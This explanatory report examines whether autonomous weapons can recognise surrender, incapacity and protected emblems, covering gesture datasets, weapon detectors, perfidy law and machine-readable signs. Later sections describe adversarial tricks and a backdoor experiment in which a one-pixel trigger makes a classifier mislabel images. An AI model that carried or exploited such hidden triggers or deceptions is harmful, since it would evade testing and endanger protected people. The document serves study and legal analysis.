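Even if a classifier recognises a posture perfectly, someone must still decide what the posture means. The table lists some postures from two datasets and the labels the datasets' developers gave them.

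| Posture | Label | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands raised | I need help | *FR-GESTURE* |
| Both hands raised, palms crossed above the head | Operation finished | *FR-GESTURE* |
| Both hands pointing to the head | Come to me | *FR-GESTURE* |
| Both hands covering the ears | I lost connection | *FR-GESTURE* |
| Fist at head level | Freeze | *FR-GESTURE* |
| Hand raised to the head | Head injury | ATRACT |

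A robot that followed the *FR-GESTURE* list would report a surrendering soldier to its command centre as a firefighter who needs support. That report would be correct by the dataset's standards. Foteinos and colleagues chose the gestures' meanings with experienced rescuers, and those meanings are sensible in a burning building.

Some of these differences are also too small to see from far away. "I need help" and "Operation finished" differ only in the position of the palms. A palm is about ten centimetres wide, so it spans only two pixels if each pixel covers five centimetres. Foteinos and colleagues photographed people from no more than about seven metres away, close enough for such details to be clear.

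Soldiers also use their hands to signal to each other. *FR-GESTURE* draws partly on tactical hand signals, and the raised fist used to stop a patrol could resemble the start of a surrender. Developers could have the classifier identify only the posture and use a separate rule to interpret it from the location and preceding events. This would make the assumption about what the posture means easier to inspect, but the rule would still have to determine whether the gesture legally counts as surrender, and it could not detect whether the gesture was sincere.

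### Recognising weapons

Many proposals for recognising surrender or civilian status rely on detecting whether a weapon is present. Weapons are harder to detect than people because they are smaller and hands or bodies often cover parts of them. In Clark's field test, for example, military software recognised imitation rifles only from 10 to 15 metres away.

*Optimizing Performance of Real-time Detection and Classification for Military Personnel and Weapons* (2024) evaluates YOLOv5, a detector that is now several generations old. The researchers trained it on 4,000 pictures from YouTube videos about guns and tested it on 1,000 others. With the standard settings, it found 73% of people and 50% of guns. After they adjusted the training, it found 87% of people and 66% of guns.

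Those results may be optimistic for the same reason as the results for rescue gestures. The 5,000 pictures came from only 343 videos, about 15 from each, and the researchers split them into training and test sets by picture, not by video. Some of the test pictures may therefore have come from videos that the detector had trained on. The study also uses the term "false positive rate" for the share of guns that the detector missed, and gives no figure for how often it would mistake a spade or a phone for a gun.

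Missing a third of guns is a serious problem for the method Devitt and colleagues suggest, in which software recognises surrender when a soldier goes from holding a gun to standing apart from it. The software must detect the gun twice, first in the soldier's hands and then on the ground. With a recall of 66% each time and independent errors, it would succeed in only 44% of cases. Checking many frames would help, but a rifle lying in long grass may stay hidden in all of them. If the software instead treated a gun's disappearance as enough evidence that the soldier had dropped it, it would classify armed soldiers as disarmed whenever it missed their guns.

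The opposite error can put an unarmed person in danger. In October 2025, a gun detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged an empty crisp packet as a possible firearm. It belonged to Taki Allen, a student waiting for a lift home after football practice. According to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025), the school's safety officials quickly established that there was no weapon, but police still handcuffed him because administrators had miscommunicated after the alert.

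The way Allen held the packet may have misled the software. Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution for School* (2025) quotes his account from a local television station. He said he held the packet with "two hands and one finger out", which is roughly how someone might hold a pistol. He also said that officers pointed a gun at him. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) classifies the event as actual harm rather than a risk.

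This incident shows that the response to a false alarm may go ahead even when a person checks the alarm and correctly rejects it. It does not give an error rate, which would require knowing how many harmless objects the system had ignored. The police had a chance to discover the mistake by searching Allen, but a weapon that fires from a distance could not make such a search.

### Context and intention

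Unlike ordinary classifiers, vision-language models can describe what a person is doing without a fixed list of labels. If the person's hands are raised, the description can take into account a rifle lying nearby, comrades who also have their hands up, or a fire that makes it more likely the person is asking for help.

Researchers have begun to test these abilities on drone images. *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026) covers vision-language understanding for low-flying drones, and *Drone-PUR* (2026) ranges from finding visual clues to reasoning about a scene. A model that did well on these tests could be useful for summarising what is visible, but the results would not show that it can predict what an armed person is about to do.

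To test that, researchers would have to cut each video before the decisive moment, have the model predict what happens next and compare its prediction with the rest of the recording. A clip might show a soldier crouching over a rifle, and the model would have to predict whether the soldier will leave it on the ground or pick it up. No public benchmark seems to do this for people in combat. War footage would often lack the answer, because a strike ends the sequence before anyone learns what the person would have done. Correctly predicting the next movement also would not establish why the person made it.

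Context can also mislead, as the backgrounds in the UrbanCars test did. Ahmad and colleagues mapped which parts of the image influenced their classifier and found that it had partly relied on the background when labelling arm injuries. Context also cannot recover an arm that the camera angle has reduced to two pixels.

### Did a South Korean sentry gun recognise surrender?

Writers on autonomous weapons sometimes cite the SGR-A1 (also called SGR-1), which supposedly solved this problem almost two decades ago. It is a fixed gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, writes that it can recognise surrender, for example when someone drops a weapon and raises both hands, but he gives no source or test results for this.

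Velez-Green also writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. Both statements can be true, since an enemy can surrender. But if they are, the software could spare someone only by recognising the gesture, even if that person was a refugee who had never carried a weapon and so had none to drop.

A photograph from 2007 offers some support. Its caption on the Human Rights Watch website (2012) describes the robot "during a test with a surrendering enemy soldier", so the developers seem to have staged a surrender. It is unclear from the caption whether the software recognised the surrender or how often they repeated the test. An abstract of *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes the software only as distinguishing humans from animals and other objects.

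Reports of early trials are less encouraging. According to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), South Korea halted a plan to replace some human guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test, because the sensors could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean troops crossing the zone. StrategyPage is a commentary site and names no official source, but if its account is right, the equipment was failing to detect people, a much earlier step than recognising surrender. The army later tested the SGR-1 at a guard post. Army Technology says the system alerts a command centre, where an operator can order it to fire.

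The gun could still plausibly recognise raised hands in good conditions, because a fixed gun can carry a larger lens than a small drone and its camera views people from the side. Velez-Green writes that it can also issue spoken warnings, so an intruder who wanted to surrender could be told how to respond. However, Samsung has denied that the gun can fire on its own, and according to the Human Rights Watch caption, a human gives the command. In the 2007 test, an operator watching the video could therefore have recognised the surrendering soldier, with or without help from the software.

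## What happens when people fake or steal a protected appearance?

A weapon that reliably holds fire when someone raises both hands gives soldiers a reason to raise theirs, even if they mean to go on fighting. The same is true of any other sign that stops an attack, such as a limp or a red cross. Better recognition of these signs makes faking them more rewarding, because the weapon then spares impostors as reliably as the people they imitate.

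### Ruses, perfidy and deceived machines

Article 37 distinguishes lawful ruses from perfidy by what the deception exploits. Hiding under leaves is a ruse because it exploits the enemy's poor view, whereas feigning surrender and then shooting is perfidy because it exploits the enemy's respect for the law. Perfidy therefore gives the enemy a reason to stop respecting the law.

| What a fighter does | Legal status |
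|---|---|
| Hides under foliage or sets up a dummy tank | Lawful ruse |
| Stops firing until an armed drone has passed | Lawful |
| Feigns surrender, then shoots the soldiers who approach | Perfidy |
| Feigns surrender to a drone, then walks away | Perfidy in a broad sense, but Article 37 covers only killing, injuring or capturing |
| Wears a pattern that makes a detector miss the wearer | Probably a lawful ruse |
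| Wears a pattern that makes a classifier report "civilian" or "Red Cross staff" | Disputed |

The second case comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). Some engineers have suggested that autonomous weapons should attack only people who are firing at that moment, since they clearly haven't surrendered. Sparrow replies that enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon came near, which they would be entitled to do. The weapon could still suppress enemy fire by staying in the area, but it could not attack troops who were moving into position.

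The fourth case may become the most common. A fighter who feigns surrender to a drone usually has nobody nearby to kill, injure or capture, and shooting down the drone hurts no one. The wording of Article 37 therefore fits an ambush of human captors much better than an escape from a machine.

On the last case, the legal scholar Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, considers whether anyone can commit perfidy against software. Article 37 concerns the confidence of "an adversary", which Kwik takes to mean a human, since a machine only executes its program. Wearing the pattern is easier to classify as perfidy if the false label leads a human operator to cancel a strike. But the wearer may know only that drones leave people with the pattern alone, not which label it produces, so intent to abuse the law would be hard to prove. If courts adopted Kwik's reading, the ban on perfidy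 would not cover deception aimed only at an autonomous weapon.

### How feigned surrenders endanger genuine ones

Suppose 100 soldiers genuinely surrender to drones during a campaign and 10 others pretend to. If the software recognises the gesture equally well in both groups, 100 of every 110 surrender signals, or 91%, are genuine. If word then spreads that the gesture works and 100 soldiers fake it, the genuine share falls to 50%. Recognising the gesture more or less accurately doesn't change that share. A classifier that finds only 80% of raised hands would register 80 genuine surrenders and 80 feigned ones, so half would still be genuine.

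Now suppose the developers retrain the system on recordings of what people did after it spared them, and set it to hold fire only when a signal is at least 80% likely to be genuine. If 100 soldiers surrender genuinely and 10 others pretend to, it spares all 110. If more than 25 pretend, fewer than 80% of the signals are genuine, and the system attacks everyone who signals surrender, including the 100 genuine soldiers, even though they behave the same as before.

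A more detailed model could use cues that separate the two groups. Suppose 90 of the 100 soldiers who are really surrendering walk away from their rifles, but only 20 of the 100 impostors do. Among people who walk away, 82% are genuine, so the system spares everyone who does. It attacks the other 80 impostors, along with 10 soldiers who are really surrendering, some of them perhaps too badly wounded to walk. The cue stops working once impostors learn it. If 90 of them walk away too, the genuine share of that group falls back to 50%.

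The system also loses the evidence that could correct it. Once it stops sparing anyone, nobody can record what the people it killed would have done, so its estimate of how many people with the protected appearance are genuine stays low even if the impostors give up.

Sparrow accepts that soldiers may attack people who appear to surrender if it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending. But even when a group has already tricked the weapon once, the attacker would have to be extremely confident that the first surrender was feigned and that the same people have the same intention now. The behaviour of other soldiers elsewhere is much weaker evidence of a group's intentions than the group's own earlier behaviour.

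An attacker also risks less by trusting a surrender made to a drone than one made to a patrol, because no soldier has to approach the enemy. If the surrender is fake, the immediate loss may be one drone. Attackers therefore have good reason to tolerate more fake surrenders before they stop honouring the signal, although impostors who escape may kill people later.

### Surrendering to a machine that cannot take prisoners

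Sparrow describes a further problem, which he credits to Shane Dunn of Australia's defence research organisation. Suppose five soldiers put down their rifles and raise their hands to an armed drone at noon. They know that it cannot take them prisoner, and no enemy troops are nearby. The drone holds fire and flies on. By four o'clock nobody has come to capture them, so they pick up their rifles and rejoin their unit. On Sparrow's account, the drone was right to spare them, and they broke no law by rejoining their unit after a reasonable time.

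A recording of these events looks just like a recording of a feigned surrender. Suppose 40 of the 100 genuine surrenders end this way, and another 10 surrenders are feigned. A system that labels everyone who fights again as an impostor will count 50 impostors among 110 people. It will estimate that 55% of surrenders are genuine, although 91% are. With the threshold of 80%, this mislabelling would make it attack everyone who surrenders. Sparrow fears that people will draw the same false conclusion and treat every surrender to a machine as perfidy.

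Sparrow writes about ethics and leaves legal questions to lawyers, who might dispute parts of this. It is unclear how long a reasonable time would be. Article 41 also withdraws protection from anyone who attempts to escape, and an attacker could argue that soldiers are trying to escape if they leave the place where they surrendered.

According to Sparrow, the military ethicist Stephen Coleman holds that nobody can surrender unless a unit is there to accept the surrender and take control of the prisoners. If so, a drone would not need to recognise surrender. But Sparrow argues that an army could then no longer justify sending drones on long patrols to choose their own targets, because this would resemble an illegal order to leave no survivors. According to Cottier's commentary, the ban on attacking soldiers who lay down their arms protects them before anyone captures them, which also counts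 against Coleman's view.

Footage transmitted by the weapon would help investigators distinguish a lawful return to the fight from a trick. Sparrow points out that when a weapon cannot transmit, impostors can destroy the evidence by destroying the weapon.

### Cheap tricks that worked

People can defeat a detector without knowing how it works. The best-known example comes from Squad X, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. In trials, Marines used robots with sensors to locate an enemy and fire grenades first (DARPA, 2018). In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a contest between Marines and a system for detecting people, which Phil Root of DARPA described to him.

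Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which draws on Scharre's book, reports that a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he approached.

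A system with a 31% chance of detecting each Marine, independently of the others, would miss all eight only about one time in 20. The true chance of detection was therefore probably lower than 31%. But some Marines moved in pairs, so the eight attempts were not fully independent, and the story is an anecdote rather than a published experiment.

The somersaults probably worked because the system had learned only from people walking. The detectors that Kramer and colleagues trained without images of people lying down also failed to detect people in that position. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test does not show what AI could do in 2023, and more varied training might well defeat the somersaults. The box and the tree are harder to counter because they hide most of the person. A civilian sheltering under cardboard or a tarpaulin would be just as hard to detect.

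The Marines' tricks were lawful because they imitated objects rather than protected people, but imitating a protected person could be just as easy. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) warns that an enemy could work out which postures or movements a classifier associates with protection, and train soldiers to adopt them. The enemy would not need a copy of the software, because soldiers could notice that drones spare comrades who limp and start limping themselves.

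Hinck and colleagues suggest training the classifier against a second network that generates misleading images, so that the classifier gets better at recognising people who fake injuries. This could help when faked injuries look different from real ones, but it cannot help when a healthy soldier's limp produces the same picture as a wounded soldier's.

Armies at war also adapt quickly to each other's sensors. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) describes how Ukraine developed acoustic sensors to locate low-flying Russian drones. Russia then made its drones quieter, and Ukraine adjusted its detection algorithms.

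### Making a weapon attack the people it should spare

Deception can also cause a weapon to attack protected people. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) warn that an enemy could cause friendly fire or unlawful strikes by manipulating what an autonomous weapon perceives. The title refers to an experiment in which small changes to pictures of school buses made a classifier label them as ostriches. They also cite an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector to alter the light falling on a stop sign, which made an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit sign.

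To make a weapon strike something harmless, an enemy presumably has to make it look like a target, as with the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. The Lieber Institute article describes a fictional case based on that experiment. An army hands out turtle figurines at a market in an occupied town, and the occupier's automatic sentry guns shoot the villagers who carry them home. The deaths cause an outcry, and the occupier withdraws the guns. Kwik adds that an enemy may also not care who gets hurt, and only want the weapon to waste its shots on anything other than the enemy's own troops.

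Some recognition rules would let someone make civilians look like enemy soldiers without using a computed pattern. Sparrow imagines a weapon that treats a person as an enemy soldier if it detects a radar reflection typical of a firearm within half a metre of a body-sized heat signature. Anyone could make villagers match that rule by handing out metal objects with a similar reflection.

An enemy with access to the training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger. Kwik describes an experiment in which researchers altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it labelled any image "8" if one extra pixel appeared in the corner. A weapon with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test, because the testers would not know the trigger. That weapon, and every other weapon built on the same model, might then misidentify anyone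 near a particular sign or colour.

More crudely, an army that wanted to stop its own soldiers from giving up could stage surrenders until the enemy's system no longer treated the signal as genuine. At the 80% threshold, 26 staged surrenders would be enough to remove protection from 100 genuine ones.

Amoroso and colleagues want a human to stay involved in the decision as a "fail-safe", because no person would mistake a bus for an ostrich. This works if the person can see the image and has time to study it. An operator who sees only the label "rifle" cannot tell that the object is a turtle. Automatic explanations of the label may not help either. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which a picture was slightly altered so that the explanation attributed the correct label, "truck", entirely to the cloudy sky behind the vehicle.

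The law is unsettled on who would be responsible for such a strike. Kwik argues that whoever distributes the turtles becomes the attacker, with all of an attacker's duties, if they intend the deaths or can reasonably foresee them. The *Oslo Manual* (2020), a set of rules drafted by legal experts, does not clearly shift those duties to someone who interferes with a weapon and only foresees that it will strike indiscriminately. On either view, the weapon's owner must keep checking that it still works. Without a clear rule, each side could blame the other, and neither might take precautions to protect the civilians.

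The experiments behind these scenarios used image classifiers and road signs, not weapons. Diverting weapons by other means is already common. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* notes that electronic warfare in Ukraine makes incoming missiles miss their targets, which raises a similar question about who is responsible for whatever they hit instead.

### Signs that a machine can read

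A weapon could detect a sign designed for machines instead of classifying people by their appearance. The table compares three such signs with the existing red cross.

| Sign | Who sends it | How a weapon checks it | How an enemy could copy or block it | Who has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender beacon | Soldiers, vehicle crews or ships that want to surrender | It listens for an agreed radio signal | Use a real beacon dishonestly, copy the signal or jam it | Most militias, and anyone whose beacon is lost or broken |
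| Cross-frequency emblem | Mainly hospitals and other fixed sites | It checks a code and a position, then waits for a reply from a tag | Steal equipment or codes, or jam the signals | Most wounded or surrendering soldiers |
| Red Cross digital emblem | Operators of protected computer systems | It would verify a digital proof of origin | Move an emblem to a military system if the checks are weak | People who have no protected computer system to mark |
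| Painted red cross | Medical staff, vehicles and buildings | It recognises the shape and colour | Paint a copy, or hide the original with smoke or dirt | Everyone outside the medical services |

Sparrow thinks surrender beacons are plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, which already carry electronics. He doubts that every infantry soldier would get one, and considers the idea "wildly implausible" for militias and insurgents. He does not say how a weapon would authenticate the signal. Cryptography could confirm that the signal came from a genuine beacon, but not that the sender meant to surrender.

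A beacon would solve the recognition problem only if armies agreed that it was the sole valid way to surrender to a machine. Otherwise, the weapon would still have to recognise raised hands and white flags. Sparrow warns that such an agreement would be disastrous for troops without a working beacon. If one soldier in ten had lost their beacon or had a flat battery, one attempt to surrender in ten would fail, however good the weapon's receiver. In the idea's defence, he notes that no system can guarantee that every surrender succeeds, so an agreed beacon might be all that anyone can demand of a weapon's designers.

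Hinck and colleagues propose a more elaborate check for hospitals:

1. The hospital constantly sends out a radar signal that contains its position and a secret code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and works out its own position by satellite navigation.
3. The weapon asks a database whether there is a protected site at that position and whether the code is authentic.
4. The weapon sends a short-range radio signal to a tag at the hospital and waits for the tag to answer.
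5. If all the answers match, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

For a missile, the first signal might arrive up to 30 seconds before impact. To prevent forgery, Hinck and colleagues would use digital certificates like those browsers use to verify websites. A trusted organisation (they suggest the ICRC) would sign each certificate and could revoke it after misuse. A certificate usually takes up one to two kilobytes, but a simple radio tag holds only about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate.

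Each step adds security but also another way to fail. Jamming can block the hospital's signal, the satellite navigation or the link to the database. Without a working link, a weapon also can't check whether a certificate has been revoked. Hinck and colleagues would refer unclear cases to a human, but they recognise that the pause gives the other side time to destroy the weapon. A forged signal is therefore useful even if the operator eventually recognises it as fake.

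The scheme does not suit people on the move. A database of fixed positions cannot track an ambulance, and a medic on foot cannot carry a radar transmitter. Hinck and colleagues suggest short-range tags for medical vehicles, because a long-range signal would reveal the vehicles' location to an enemy who ignores the law. For most people without an emblem, including wounded and surrendering soldiers, they rely on image recognition instead.

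One proposed sign needs no radio link. Some missiles navigate by measuring the height of the ground below and comparing it with a stored map. If medics arranged a field hospital's tents or containers in a cross of fixed dimensions, such a missile could detect the shape and break off its attack. Jamming would not hide this sign, but an enemy could arrange containers around an ammunition store in the same cross.

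The digital emblem is the furthest along of the three new signs, but it has a different purpose. ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) explains that it would mark digital assets so that attackers spare them in cyber operations. A hospital's server, for example, could carry a digital equivalent of the red cross on the hospital's roof. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on it. Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) reports that the ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva in July.

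A draft from the IETF discussions requires authentication, so that nobody can transfer an emblem from a medical system to a military one. It also rules out any central authority over the emblem's use, although Hinck and colleagues recommend one. A single authority makes revocation simple, but every army has to trust it. If each state issues its own emblems, its enemies have to decide whether to trust them.

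Even when the set of users is small and well defined, people dispute who should qualify for an emblem. Ermert reports in *DIEM* that the IETF postponed starting work on digital emblems because participants disagreed about this. The IETF's *Reply to LS on initiation of two new work items* adds that the group will not define emblems that have no physical counterpart. Wounded or surrendering soldiers wear no physical emblem marking them as protected, so the project is unlikely to produce a digital one for them.

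Software that recognises the painted red cross would need no new equipment on the ground and could prevent some mistakes by human attackers. Devitt and colleagues describe the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and attacks by the Saudi-led coalition on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their positions and displayed a protective sign, but the attackers mistook them for military targets. Software might have recognised the sign, if the sensor could register it. In Yemen, most of the attacks on hospitals happened when forces chose targets at short notice, which leaves little time to check a list of protected sites.

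But the sign doesn't show who painted it. Hinck and colleagues show two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, which differ mainly in the small emblems on the medics' vehicle. Someone could paint the same emblems on the engineers' vehicle. People can photograph this kind of misuse and embarrass the army responsible. A false radio signal is harder to expose because it can't be photographed, and the drone's operators may never find out that it led the drone to spare a target.

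### Strict checks or loose ones

Strict authentication works best for institutions. A hospital has electricity, staff, a known address and time to apply for a certificate. A soldier who has just lost a leg has none of these, and neither does a militia fighter who decides to surrender during a battle. The law protects both of them whether or not they carry a device. A weapon that spares only people with valid credentials may reject nearly all impostors, but it will also attack legally protected people who have no credentials.

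A weapon could accept either a valid credential or an ordinary sign such as raised hands. This keeps the protection open to people without credentials, but impostors will then use the ordinary sign, so checking credentials does little to stop them.

Issuing credentials could make things worse for people without one. Suppose 100 soldiers genuinely surrender and 50 pretend to, so 67% of surrender signals are genuine. Then an army issues beacons, and 90 of the genuine soldiers use them while the impostors have none. Of the 60 people who now raise their hands without a beacon, only 10 are genuine, or 17%. Those ten soldiers are behaving as before, but an operator now has more reason to distrust them, and a retrained classifier could be more likely to reject their surrender. If the impostors get beacons too, a beacon becomes much weaker evidence that a surrender is genuine.

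Devitt and colleagues propose a network whose checks would be neither as strict as a signature requirement nor as loose as accepting any report. It would collect reports about protected people and places from many sources and keep them in a record that is hard to alter. Sources could build up a reputation, so a report would not need one authority's signature to count. Several independent reports that a school is sheltering families are harder to fake than one. But building a reputation takes time, and somebody has to notice and report a person before the network can help them, so it would do little for a soldier who surrendered ten seconds ago.

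Another approach is to hold fire without deciding whether the signal is genuine. *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) lists refusing to attack and referring the decision to a human among the possible responses to an ambiguous surrender. The drone could keep watching while troops come to take the person prisoner. This protects people without credentials and gives an impostor only a delay, provided that the troops arrive in time. Hinck and colleagues put the flight time of small drones at 45 minutes at most, so if the nearest troops are two hours away, the drone has to leave before they arrive. An enemy could also occupy many drones at once by having a few soldiers raise their hands to each of them.

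## Can surrender or incapacity be learned from examples at all?

A classifier that recognises raised hands perfectly has learned a posture, but the law protects people because they are surrendering or unable to fight. A model can learn such a category from labelled examples only if three conditions hold:

- Competent people who label the same case mostly choose the same label.
- The sensor data determine the right label closely enough.
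- The examples cover the kinds of cases that the model will meet in use.

Handwritten digits meet all three conditions. People rarely disagree about whether a digit is a 7, the image contains everything needed to identify it, and a few thousand samples show most ways of writing it. Surrender, incapacity and direct participation in hostilities each fall short on at least one condition, and the remedy depends on which. Developers can collect more examples if the existing ones cover too few cases, or fit better sensors if the image leaves out the deciding fact, but neither will help if lawyers disagree about the answer.

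### Do lawyers and soldiers agree on the labels?

The treaties do not list the gestures that count as surrender, so *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) compares military manuals. The manuals agree most about a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. Many of them, including those of the United States, France and Cameroon, accept this as surrender, but they disagree about the white flag.

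| State | Meaning of a white flag in its military guidance |
|---|---|
| Belgium, Cameroon, Dominican Republic, France | Surrender |
| United States | A wish to negotiate |
| Canada, Côte d'Ivoire | Not necessarily surrender |
| United Kingdom | Legally a wish to communicate, but in practice surrender if individual soldiers or a small party show it |

The ICRC cites this disagreement as a reason machines may misread surrender. Its own glossary lists raising a white flag among the ways to surrender.

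Such disagreement limits how well any model can score. Suppose 100 videos show soldiers with a white flag, and in 70 of them the soldiers also drop their weapons and raise their hands. An officer following the French manual labels all 100 as surrender, while an officer following the American manual labels only those 70. A model's labels can match both officers' labels on those 70 videos, but only one officer's label on each of the other 30. Its average agreement with the two officers therefore can't exceed 85%, however many videos it trains on.

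An army could avoid this by using only its own manual to label the videos. The model would then learn a consistent rule, but enemy soldiers might have learned a different one. A soldier who waves a white flag to surrender could face a weapon trained to treat the flag as a request to talk.

Disagreement about what a white flag means matters less if the possible meanings call for the same action. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, write that the side showing the flag must stop firing, and that the other side should then stop too. A system could therefore hold fire and alert an operator without determining what the flag means, but it would still have to work out whom the flag covers. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and Argentine fire killed three British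 soldiers who went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. The shots may have come from soldiers who had not seen the flag, in which case a single label for everyone in the Argentine position would have been wrong for some of them.

Competent people can also recognise a gesture correctly but disagree about whether it counts as surrender. During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of a truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. The scholar Adam Roberts later called that advice "dogmatic and wrong", and Buchan agrees. If a classifier's training data had been labelled using the lawyer's rule, it would not have saved the insurgents, even if it recognised gestures perfectly.

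A related dispute is whether people can surrender to an attacker that cannot take them prisoner. The American manual says that a surrender takes effect only if the opposing side can feasibly accept it. In one of its examples, an anti-aircraft crew fire at one plane and raise their hands seconds before another attacks. Their surrender does not take effect because the second plane cannot land to take them prisoner. Jasutis and colleagues reject the feasibility condition because Article 41 protects people from the moment they clearly express an intention to surrender. Armed drones cannot take prisoners either, so developers would have to settle this dispute before labelling any footage of people surrendering to one.

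States and the ICRC disagree about when a civilian who has directly participated in hostilities regains protection. Suppose a farmer plants bombs on five nights and spends the next day at home. The ICRC would consider the farmer protected that day, even if another attack is likely. The United States rejects what it calls "revolving door" protection for civilians who repeatedly join the fighting, so its forces might treat the farmer as a target. Even a complete record of the farmer's movements would not settle how to label the farmer. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with the American one.

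Studies of how often lawyers or soldiers agree on surrender or direct participation are hard to find. *Unreliable protection*, by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, instead tested judgements of proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage of an attack. The participants were experts from 11 countries and officers from two (289 academics and 234 officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute). *In Bello Proportionality*, an article on the philosophical implications, says they did not reasonably converge on how many civilian deaths an attack may cause. Agreement may well be higher on an ordinary surrender, which calls for a yes or no rather than a number. Still, the experiment shows that developers cannot assume experts agree and should measure agreement before they train a system.

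### Does surrender depend on a hidden intention?

Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising three intentions:

1. The soldiers intend to stop fighting and place themselves under the enemy's control.
2. They intend to signal this so that others notice.
3. They intend to make the signal so plain that failing to notice it would be negligent or unreasonable.

The third matters because the signal itself changes the soldiers' status. On Sparrow's account, soldiers surrender by signalling surrender, just as people make a promise by saying "I promise". Certain conditions must also hold, above all that the soldiers really mean to stop fighting. A soldier who privately wants to give up but has not signalled it remains a lawful target.

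Surrender is easier to learn than many hidden conditions, such as a disease without visible symptoms, because it requires a signal that soldiers make in order to be seen. But a camera cannot record whether they mean it. Sparrow thinks recognising this intention is very hard for machines, partly because soldiers may feign surrender and partly because the signals vary between countries and types of unit.

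Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that attackers don't have to infer an unexpressed intention to surrender. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" the intention, so the person surrendering has to make it clear. He adds that recognised gestures usually also make the person less dangerous, as when a soldier lays down a rifle. He concludes that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and says some existing platforms already do. Public accounts of the best-known candidate, the South Korean sentry gun, give no error rates to support his claim.

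A case from the 1956 uprising in Hungary supports Wood's reading of the law. Jasutis and colleagues describe how Tamás Kaszás, an insurgent leader, carried a hidden pistol during a confrontation with government forces. When asked to give it up, he argued with the officer in charge and drew it from his coat, and the officer's men shot him. He may have meant to hand it over or to fire it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that he had not clearly signalled surrender, but did not determine what he had intended.

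Wood's reply removes much of the need to detect sincerity, since soldiers who clearly signal surrender are protected until they commit a hostile act or try to escape. But whether a signal is clear can depend on facts outside the picture. In one of Jasutis and colleagues' test cases, 40 soldiers lay down their weapons and walk towards an enemy trench. When they are 50 metres away, 20 start running. They may be fleeing fire from their own side, or they may be attacking. It matters whether the soldiers in the trench had told the 40 to walk slowly, but silent drone video would not include that instruction.

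A simple visual rule would also misclassify some cases. According to the official commentary on Article 41, soldiers taken by surprise may surrender by raising their arms while still carrying weapons, so a rule that requires a dropped rifle would miss them. The same rule would count soldiers who throw away their rifles and run as surrendering, although they are retreating and the law allows attacks on retreating troops. For aircraft, Wood lists waggling the wings as a signal of surrender, but Jasutis and colleagues say that aircrews have no universally accepted way to surrender.

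### When different cases produce the same picture

Incapacity is harder to see than surrender because wounded people may not be able to signal anything. Suppose a drone films a group of motionless figures, some of them incapacitated and others healthy soldiers taking cover. If they all look alike, the software cannot tell them apart.

| Rule | Incapacitated people attacked | Lawful targets spared |
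|---|---|---|
| Attack everyone | 60 | 0 |
| Choose at random for each person | About 30 | About 20 |
| Spare everyone | 0 | 40 |

The fewest mistakes any rule can expect to make is 40, by sparing everyone. This is the irreducible error, and more training pictures would not lower it. They would only let the developers measure the 60% more precisely. In general, if p(x) is the share of people producing picture x who are incapacitated, then

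irreducible error = E[ min( p(x), 1 − p(x) ) ]

where E is the average over all the pictures the system will receive. For each picture, the best a classifier can do is to choose the more common label, so it is wrong about the smaller group. If p(x) is 0.6 for every picture, the irreducible error is 0.4, or 40 mistakes in 100.

Better information can reduce this error. Suppose the drone keeps watching for ten minutes. In that time, 30 of the 40 healthy soldiers move away, and 6 of the 60 incapacitated people crawl a little or wave an arm. A classifier that labels everyone who moved as healthy and everyone else as incapacitated makes 16 mistakes instead of 40. The error is therefore irreducible only for a particular set of sensor data, and a longer recording or a closer view may reduce it.

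Some evidence suggests that extra frames help models answer questions about images of casualties. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tested five vision-language models on images of battlefield first aid. On 204 questions that came with several frames, removing all but the first frame lowered the accuracy of four models by 7.8 to 12.7 percentage points. The fifth lost only 2.5 points, which could be chance. The medical treatment in these images makes it obvious that someone is hurt, so the test doesn't measure how much extra frames would help with a motionless body seen from the air.

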